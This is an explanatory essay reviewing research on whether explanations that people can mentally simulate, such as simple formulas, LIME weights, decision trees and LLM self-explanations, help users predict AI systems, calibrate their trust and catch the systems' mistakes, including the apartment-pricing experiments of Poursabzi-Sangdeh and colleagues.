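# Do Explanations That People Can Mentally Simulate Build Trust in AI Systems?

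## What does it mean to simulate an AI system mentally, and when is trust in it calibrated?

A person mentally simulates an AI system by working out in their head what the system will output. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to their users, have expected simulation to make people's trust better founded. They reason that someone who can follow how a system gets from its input to its answer should also be able to tell which answers to believe.

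Some systems are easy to simulate. Take a program that prices flats from two features. It starts at $40,000, adds $5,000 for every square metre and adds $30,000 for every bathroom. A flat of 60 square metres with one bathroom comes out at $370,000, which a reader can check in a few seconds. A reader can also see where the program will go wrong. It has no term for damp, so a ruin and a renovated flat of the same size get the same price. (Researchers have run experiments on apartment-price models much like this one.)

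A person can't mentally simulate a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this way. The model produces text in fragments of words, computing each one from billions of stored numbers. Someone doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need more than thirty years to do a billion of them, and even after working out a fragment would not know why the model produces that one.

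Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the property that the price program has and the language model lacks *simulatability*. In his strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory don't vary enough for this to matter much. A model's type therefore does little to determine whether it is simulatable. A price formula with two thousand features is still a simple sum, but nobody can hold it in their head, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Size can also mislead. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, may have a thousand endpoints and still need only ten questions for any one case, so a person could replay a single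 prediction without grasping the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies Lipton's definition when limiting the depth of decision trees so that people can work through them.

A person can calculate a model's output without understanding what its weights mean. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. A person could simulate that model perfectly and wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

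Lipton's definition describes a model, but researchers need a task to find out what people can do with one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the system is wrong, so a participant who predicts $370,000 for the ruin has succeeded. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an explanation, an input and an output, and says what must change to get a different output. For example, adding 16 square metres, or a bathroom and 10 square metres, would raise the system's output for the flat to $450,000.

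Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for variants of the counterfactual task, including a reversed one in which the experimenter changes the input and asks for the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this variant to systems that answer questions about a text. A predictor sees the original question, the system's answer and a changed question, then predicts the system's new answer, once without an explanation and once with it. Only the improvement between the two attempts is credited to the explanation. This is sensible because people who know the subject can often guess a competent system's answer without an explanation. Simulatability in this wider sense is how well a person can predict a system's output from its inputs and either an explanation or a view of its workings.

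### Explanations after the fact

When a system is too large to step through, its developers can still explain an answer after the system has produced it. Lipton calls this *post-hoc* explanation and contrasts it with transparency, where people look at the workings themselves. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a well-known post-hoc method, LIME, which treats the system as a black box. To explain one answer, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by removing words from a text, and runs the system on each copy. It then fits a small weighted sum, *g*, to the outputs of the system, *f*, by minimising *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* on those copies, *π* gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and *Ω*(*g*) is the complexity of *g*. A doctor whose software outputs "flu" might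 then see that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

The doctor can simulate *g*, the small stand-in for the software. Whether that amounts to simulating the software itself depends on how closely the two match. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for a match only near the case being explained, so *g* may not match the software for a patient with quite different symptoms.

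*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the output, and its *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, if developers train a second program on explanations that people wrote, its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing in the training ties them to what the original system computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the real reason.

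People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the system and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies, and they prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees.

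Simulation can serve as one of these indirect tests, though it is better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than that it is faithful. If people follow an explanation correctly and arrive at a different output from the system's, the explanation is unfaithful at least for that input. If they arrive at the same output, they may still have reasoned differently from the system. Someone could predict the price program's outputs quite well from a long list of its past prices without learning that it adds up floor area and bathrooms. Inferring the same reasoning from matching outputs requires assuming that two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions that researchers in the field tend to rely on without stating.

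### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

The standard definitions of trust in machines come from work on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as switching the autopilot on or accepting a recommendation. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, and operators who are confident in their own skill tend to take manual control when their trust in the system is low. Trust ratings on a questionnaire can therefore differ from how often people accept a system's answers, and an experiment that reports only one of these measures doesn't establish the other.

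People sometimes trust automation too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the established terms *misuse* for inappropriate reliance, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and *disuse* for rejecting capable automation. Research on AI advice uses a narrower term, *overreliance*, for accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

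Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when its level matches what the automation can do. They add two refinements that matter a lot for AI. *Resolution* is how much trust varies with a system's capability, so a person who trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Fully calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, so a person may trust one answer and doubt the next.

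Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust *warranted* only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic tool because it has an attractive interface. If the tool happens to be excellent, the user's trust is at the right level but still unwarranted, because it would stay just as high if the diagnoses got worse. One could test for this by measuring trust, secretly degrading the system, and measuring again. If trust doesn't fall, something other than the system's trustworthiness was causing it.

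Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people trust a system in order to anticipate how it will behave when something is at stake. Simulatability matters here because a person who can predict a system's outputs can anticipate its behaviour. But they accept it only as a proxy, and their reasons seem good. Being able to predict a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Some of what people trust a system to do, such as protecting their privacy or treating groups equally, never shows up in a single output. They also argue that trust requires risk, so a study that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Many of the evaluation methods in use when they wrote did not meet that standard.

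### One hundred cases

An example shows why the level of trust alone is not enough to tell whether trust is calibrated. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people, Ana and Ben, use its answers, and when they reject one, they give the opposite answer. The table adds a third user who accepts every answer.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct final decisions |
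|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 84 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

Ana and Ben each accept 80 of 100 answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so both look perfectly calibrated by their overall acceptance rate. Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, as he would if he picked at random. Ana accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance is half of Ben's, and she also rejects half as many right answers.

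The last column is less intuitive. Ben would do better to stop thinking and accept everything, since that would take him from 68 correct decisions to 80. An explanation that merely made him more trusting, on every answer alike, would therefore improve his results. It could never take him past 80, the AI's own score. Only someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, as Ana partly can, gets beyond what the AI achieves alone. (With questions that have more than two possible answers, the figures also depend on how well each person does unaided.)

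Lipton asked what trust in a model could mean. If it meant confidence that the model performs well, he argued, accuracy figures would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. But accuracy figures don't show which cases the model gets right, and trust can also depend on that. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a model that is right only half the time. If it is right mostly on a recognisable kind of case, and an explanation reveals this pattern, a user has good reason to trust the model on those cases even though its overall accuracy is unchanged.

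### The claim in four links

The hope that people place in simulatable explanations is really a chain of separate claims.

1. The explanation lets people predict what the system will do.
2. Being able to predict the system changes how much they trust it.
3. The changed trust follows correctness, rising on right answers and falling on wrong ones.
4. The decisions that people and the system reach together get better.

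Well before modern AI, Lee and See advised designers to simplify a system's algorithms, or to reveal intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, and to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". They held that appropriate trust can let a person and a machine together outperform either one alone. They also thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice if people could judge it more accurately.

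Ribeiro and colleagues gave a more specific reason. Users know things that the system's training did not capture, and they can apply this knowledge once they see the system's reasons. Their example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scores 94% on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either belief. The word appears in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. Anyone who reads that explanation can see that the classifier will fail elsewhere, so the explanation rightly lowers trust.

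The expectation also attracted government funding. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and another working on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its intended users as analysts who must decide which of a system's many alerts are false alarms, and operators who must decide which missions to hand to an autonomous vehicle. In the programme's model, an explanation improves the user's *mental model*, their inner picture of how the system works, which in turn affects task performance and trust. One proposed measure of the mental model was whether users could predict what the system would do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) sets out much the same sequence, which it introduces with the words "by hypothesis".

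The steps from explanation to prediction, trust and better decisions can each fail separately. An explanation may be too long to use, or may describe a substitute model that behaves differently from the system. Being able to predict a system may not change how much people trust it. Jacovi and colleagues note that a layperson can follow a small decision tree on a specialist medical question without knowing whether its reasoning is sound. Trust may also rise for both right and wrong answers, a danger Lipton saw in explanations that developers tune to satisfy users. And a person who correctly doubts an answer may not have a better one.

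Explanations can improve users' decisions without teaching them anything about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and make better decisions.

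## Which explanations help people predict what a system will do?

Some explanations help people predict a system's outputs, but no kind helps everywhere. A format that works on one dataset can fail on another, and people who can describe a system well sometimes predict its outputs badly.

### How a simulation experiment runs

In a typical experiment, participants look at some inputs and the system's outputs, and then guess its outputs on new inputs. Next they study examples with explanations and guess again on inputs they haven't seen. The effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy from the first round of guesses to the second. If someone gets 12 of 20 right in the first round (60%) and 15 of 20 right in the second (75%), the effect is 15 percentage points.

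Part of that gain may come from practice, because people learn about a system from seeing more examples, even without explanations. Researchers can measure this effect with a control group that studies the same examples without explanations. If the control group's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the explanations account for only 5 of the 15 points.

Explanations can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its explanation highlights "dreadful" as a word that counted towards "negative". A participant who sees the highlight can name the output without learning anything about the program. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *ConSim* with a three-phase test. The first phase introduces the task. The second shows examples with the system's outputs and, in some versions, explanations. The third asks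 for predictions on new inputs without explanations.

Participants can sometimes predict a system's outputs from their own knowledge of the subject, without using the explanations. If a system is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanations and answers every question correctly will predict 95% of its outputs. Researchers can guard against this by choosing test cases so that the system is wrong on half of them, which lowers the same participant's score to 50%.

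### What the earlier experiments found

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied how different kinds of complexity affect people's use of rules. Participants read if-then rules about recipes or medical treatments, which varied in length, in the number of newly defined concepts and in how often terms were repeated. New concepts slowed people down a lot. If a rule recommends a drug for patients with "unstable vitals", for example, the reader has to look up what counts as unstable. Repeated terms had much less effect. Overall, complexity mostly slowed people down, and its effect on accuracy was less clear.

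Later results fit that last finding. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found no significant difference in people's accuracy between decision trees two and three levels deep, or between explanations with three weights and with six. All of these explanations are small, so we can't infer how accurate people would be with a tree ten levels deep.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation under controls like those above. One classifier sorted film reviews and another predicted people's income from a table of personal details. Clear benefits were rare, but LIME's weighted sums helped people predict the income classifier's outputs, and a method that compares a case with typical examples helped in counterfactual simulation. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it had helped them.

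*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of test to image classifiers, using heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Heatmaps helped people work out that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. They also helped with a classifier of leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. They did not help people understand the failures of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. This may be because a heatmap marks a place in the picture without showing which feature mattered there. *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues) later extended simulation tests to explanations built from higher-level concepts, but it used text instead of images and language models instead of human participants.

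Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well people could predict the actions of a system that makes a series of decisions. They showed 124 students with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game. The agent had learned by trial and error which actions earn the most points. At each of 14 decisions, it chose which object on the map its tank would attack. Participants clicked on the object they expected it to choose, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. One group saw heatmaps of the parts of the map that influenced the agent. Another saw bars that broke down the agent's predicted score for each action, for example into points for destroying an enemy fort and points lost for damaging a friendly one. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

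At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. Some participants who had seen the score bars noticed a flaw in the agent that nobody without the bars noticed. The agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side in situations where it would never do so.

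For prediction, however, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy at three of the 14 decisions, and the group with none had the highest. In one of these cases, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. A participant with both explanations considered the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy each one was, and predicted the wrong action. Participants with both explanations also felt more pressed for time than one would expect from the separate burdens of the two explanations.

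The explanations helped people predict other decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had something else to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people did not expect this, but those who had seen the score bars predicted it more often than those who had not. No group showed signs of getting better at predicting over the 14 decisions. The experiment gives good reason to measure prediction directly, because people can describe a system accurately and still not know what it will do next.

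### How people use weights and rules

These experiments measured whether explanations helped, but gave little evidence about why they often failed to. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) note that Hase and Bansal attributed the failures to poor explanations or to participants forgetting the examples, but tested neither idea. The same three researchers have since run two pairs of studies on how people reason. In each pair, they first listened to students think aloud, then ran a large online experiment and fitted a model of human reasoning to the answers.

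*Rules or Weights?* compares two common formats for explaining small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes such as alcohol content or height. One format gave a weight for each attribute. To simulate the system, a person multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero. The other format was a decision tree. Both explanations only approximated the network, and the researchers chose cases so that each one agreed with it 90% of the time.

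The 24 students who thought aloud rarely used the weights as written. Some did rough arithmetic on the few attributes with the biggest effects. Others skipped the multiplication and went by impressions, for example that a wide mushroom is probably Type 1. With the tree, students followed the branches from the top, and when it was out of sight they tried to recall each question and threshold. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72.

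In the larger experiment, 340 people each made 40 forward predictions and 40 counterfactual changes, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results describe only people who understood the format. With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. From memory, they correctly predicted 63.9% for both. Someone who applied the tree without error would have scored 90%.

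Keeping the explanation in view made no significant difference for people given weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that people absorb weights more easily than rules. That seems right for the wines, where the weights group scored 72.3% from memory, well above the rules group. On the mushrooms, the weights group reached only 65.6% even while looking at the weights, so there may have been little for them to absorb. The mushroom data contain more relationships that a weighted sum can't capture. LIME also explains outputs with weights, so its success in Hase and Bansal's experiment may not extend to tables that weights describe less well.

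Counterfactual simulation, in which participants had to change one attribute so that the network would switch its answer, was harder. On the wines they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. Some students worked backwards to find the change. One needed to lower a total by 290 and saw that height had a weight of 90, so the height had to fall by a little over 3, and the student suggested reducing it by 4. Others moved an attribute across a threshold in the tree. Some repeated a change they had made on an earlier case, which is quick but often doesn't suit the new case.

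The researchers inferred the strategies of 340 people using CoXAM, a simulated user with imperfect memory that weighs accuracy against effort. Its forward accuracy closely matched the participants' across conditions (a correlation of 0.91), but the strategies it attributes to them are still inferences. On the wines, CoXAM was right 73.3% of the time when it used impressions and 48.1% when it used rough arithmetic, which is no better than chance. The wine attributes have larger values, which make mistakes in mental arithmetic more likely. On the mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate than impressions, at 62.7% against 52.8%. In the counterfactual task, CoXAM attributed about 43% of the answers people gave with rules to repeating an earlier change, which was the least accurate strategy.

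CoXAM also did better on counterfactuals when it moved an attribute well past the explanation's threshold instead of just over it. Because the stand-in and the network switch answers at different points, even a person who follows the explanation exactly can make a change that flips the stand-in's answer but not the network's.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested two kinds of bar chart with 335 participants, using explanations specific to each case. One chart showed only how important each attribute was. The other also showed which answer the attribute counted towards. Nearly everyone who saw the direction added up the bars on each side and chose the answer with the larger total. People who saw only importance used several strategies. Between 22% and 35% of their sessions best fitted a strategy of ignoring the explanation. A few people looked for patterns in the importance scores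 without checking the attributes' values, a strategy that doesn't work well.

Participants predicted best while they could see the directional chart, but adding up its bars nearly gives the answer. The test without explanations is a better measure of what they had learned. In that test, participants who had trained with either chart generally did better than a group that had never seen one, though the advantage varied across the three datasets. Many who had trained with directional bars stopped adding up contributions once the bars were removed and went back to watching a few attributes that seemed important.

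### Explanations that language models write

A language model usually explains itself in sentences, and a reader has to infer from them how it will answer other questions, without weights to add or branches to follow. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it also to say that pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

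Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures. *Simulation precision* is the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer that a reader would infer from the explanation, counting only questions that the explanation settles. *Simulation generality* is the variety of those questions, calculated as one minus their average similarity to each other.

Chen and colleagues use "Humans do not consume meat" as an example of a very general explanation. Suppose a model gives this explanation and then answers five more questions (the questions and answers are invented).

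| Question | What the reader infers | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would a Texan order a steak? | No | Yes |
| Do people in Japan eat chicken? | No | Yes |
| Could a butcher make a living in Paris? | No | Yes |
| Would a strict vegetarian eat lamb? | No | No |
| Do cows eat grass? | Can't tell | Yes |

From the explanation, a reader can infer answers to four of the questions, but only one matches the model's answer, so precision is 25%. The four questions are quite different, so if their average similarity is 0.3, generality is 0.7. "Muslims do not consume pork" would let the reader infer answers to fewer kinds of question, perhaps one about bacon and one about ham. If their average similarity were 0.8, generality would be only 0.2, but the model might well answer both as the reader expects, making precision 100%. An explanation can therefore apply to many cases and mislead people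 about most of them. Generality and precision were essentially unrelated in Chen and colleagues' data.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions, and three people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, averaged about 80%. It was similar whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. Precision was much lower for bad explanations, falling from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had rejected.

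Guessing, which would give about 50%, is too low a baseline for judging the 80% figure. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who ignored the explanations and always gave the right answer would have matched about 76% of those outputs. The rate for the follow-up questions could be higher or lower, since they may have been easier or harder. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers before seeing the explanations, so their figure shows how consistently a model's answers match its explanation, not how much people learned from it. Both models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

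Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Raters agreed with each other far more than that, so noise in the ratings can't explain the weak correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model any easier to predict.

Language models usually write more than a yes or a no, and nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, score predictions of content instead. If a model explains that its summary includes the key event and any quotations, a reader can expect both in its summary of another article. Precision is the share of expected items that appear in the new summary.

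GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did well on news summaries, with a precision of 0.81 when it reasoned first and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. On medical suggestions, its precision was 0.51 and 0.59 respectively. Its medical explanations were also much less general, because they depended on a particular patient's symptoms. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that this kind of test may suit skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than tasks that draw on the model's stored knowledge.

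The gap in precision between the two tasks is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the automatic step that split explanations into separate items was correct for 96% of the news explanations and only 57% of the medical ones. Common sense may also partly explain the news result, since most people would expect a news summary to mention the main event regardless of the model's explanation.

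### Language models in place of human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, especially when every explanation needs several follow-up questions, so researchers have started asking language models to make the predictions instead. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other, and they used it in place of people for a second task, choosing which of two replies readers had preferred. On that task, though, the human judges agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, so that level of agreement was easy to match.

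In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of people. They ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, far less than human studies would cost, and the results ranked ways of explaining text classifiers consistently. They presented the method as an approximation that could show where human studies would be worth paying for.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes those scores harder to interpret. It broadly reproduced the earlier ranking, then tested how much the simulators needed the explanations. Simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations, still scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. A simulator that scores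 70% must therefore reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts mislead both.

Adding explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that answer. Simulators scored the same on average with both. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and that the explanations change few of their answers, though they don't claim that the explanations go unused. The clearest gains came when the possible answers were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and a simulator's own knowledge was less help. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered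 its score.

*ConSim* had already replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1" to try to stop the simulator from solving the task itself. The follow-up showed that an explanation can undo this by revealing what a label stands for. The researchers tested an explanation that only names the hidden category, for example by linking "Class_1" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

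Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every such test, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't already do. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also get more answers right without them.

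## Do people who can predict a system trust it more or catch more of its mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who can predict a model trust it more and catch more of its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, preregistering their hypotheses before collecting the data. Showing people a short formula made a pricing model much easier to predict, but they did not reliably follow the model more closely. In three of the four experiments, people who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's most obvious mistake.

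### One model, presented four ways

Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. They could see eight facts about each flat, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the maintenance fee. Four groups, assigned at random, had help from a model. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

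The researchers gave the two models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and picked ordinary flats for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone with a model therefore saw the same predicted prices for these flats, so if these groups behaved differently, the cause had to be the presentation or chance.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats. Those with a model saw its price, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. They went on to twelve new flats, each in three steps:

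1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction and rated how confident they were that it was right.
3. They gave their own estimate of the sale price.

Simulation error is how far the participant's guess at the model's prediction is from the actual prediction. Deviation is how far the participant's own estimate of the sale price is from the model's prediction, and prediction error is how far that estimate is from the actual sale price. For example, the model priced one of the test flats at $1 million, and it sold for $925,000. If a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million and then settles on an estimate of $900,000, the simulation error is $200,000, the deviation is $100,000 and the prediction error is $25,000. Deviation measures reliance on the model, and the confidence rating in the second step is the closest thing in the experiment to a measure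 of trust.

### A bathroom worth $350,000

The last two of the twelve flats had odd layouts, and the model overpriced both. The reason is easy to see from the formula. The published predictions of the two-feature model all fit this one:

price = $1,000 × square feet + $350,000 × bathrooms − $260,000

The model predicts $840,000 for an ordinary one-bedroom flat of 750 square feet with one bathroom, close to the actual sale price of $849,000. Another one-bedroom flat had the same floor area but two bathrooms, which raised the prediction to $1,190,000, although the flat sold for $649,000.

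The researchers invented the final flat to make the problem worse. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (about 67 square metres). The formula adds $726,000 for the floor area and $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, then subtracts $260,000. The result is $1,516,000, shown to participants as $1.5 million. The same flat with one bathroom would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000, although in a flat this small they take up living space.

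In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) attributed the error to the models not accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The two-feature model has no term for bedrooms. The eight-feature model does, but it can't represent a ratio either because it only adds up separate contributions. It predicts a price of $1,475,960 for the same flat.

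A participant with the two-feature formula could work all of this out. The researchers expected that seeing a formula would help people correct the mistake, but they left the direction open in their preregistered hypothesis because they thought people who understand a model may also be more inclined to follow it.

### What people did with the formula

The two-feature formula made the model easier to predict. The group that saw it had a much lower simulation error than the others, and the largest gap between any two groups was $129,000, about 11% of the average sale price. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted the model's prices least accurately of the four groups, even less accurately than those who saw no formula.

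The effect on trust was small. People with the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the closed eight-feature model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all prices by ten to match ordinary American prices, the difference was no longer significant.

Reliance changed even less. In both experiments, people with the two-feature formula and people with the closed eight-feature model did not differ significantly in how far their price estimates were from the model's on the ten ordinary flats. The researchers designed the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model itself, so copying its prices would have improved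 their results.

One reason may be that a simple model can look incomplete. Participants with the two-feature model knew facts that it did not use, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after an example in which a model predicts that someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should override the prediction. Participants may have thought they had similar grounds for adjusting the predicted price, although the six extra facts made the predictions hardly any more accurate.

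On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a closed box. The group with the two-feature formula barely corrected the model, giving an average estimate of $1.48 million. The effect was modest, but it was contrary to what the researchers expected. Judging from the paper's statistical tables, people with a visible formula deviated from the model's price by about $37,000 less than the others, or about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). In the repeat experiment, the gap was about $7,000 on a flat that the model priced at $150,000, or 0.34 standard deviations.

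The three-bathroom flat never existed, so nobody knows what it would have sold for, and "correction" here means only moving away from a price that is almost certainly too high. The two-bathroom flat was real, but the results for it are less clear. In both experiments, people who saw a formula estimated its price less accurately than people who saw a closed box, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. Participants without any model estimated this flat's price more accurately than those with one.

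### Why the effect disappeared and came back

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the order of the tasks and had 1,000 participants estimate the prices of all twelve flats before seeing the model. Participants then went back through the flats with the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate *weight of advice*, how far a person moves towards the model's prediction as a share of the gap between that prediction and their first estimate. If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. This measure separates people who moved towards the model from people who already agreed with it.

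Participants gave all their estimates first because of a problem in an earlier small trial. In that trial, they saw the model's prediction after estimating each flat, and those with the two-feature formula soon began to make first estimates close to the predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had absorbed the formula. This is useful on ordinary flats, but a person who has started to price flats as the model does is less able to check it independently.

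This time, people who saw a formula corrected the odd flats as well as everyone else did. There was also some sign that a visible formula increased reliance on the ordinary flats. The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups that saw one, and 0.55 in the group with the closed two-feature model. The preregistered comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the closed eight-feature one, showed no significant difference. But an overall comparison of visible with closed models, which the researchers report only in an appendix, did show one (p = 0.001). The same overall comparison in the first experiment points the other way, with people who saw a formula following the model slightly less (p = 0.016). So the second link in the chain, from prediction to trust, has some support here, but the effect changes direction with the procedure. (A further group in this experiment saw the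 closed model under the label "Human Expert" and followed it no more closely.)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes in the first two experiments but not in the third. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their own guess at the model's prediction when they made their final estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula had correctly guessed that the model would give a very high price. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a better anchor. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed participants their own earlier estimate of the sale price.

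The other reason is *information overload*. A display full of weights may distract people from the flat, so that they don't notice that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment studied every flat before they saw the weights.

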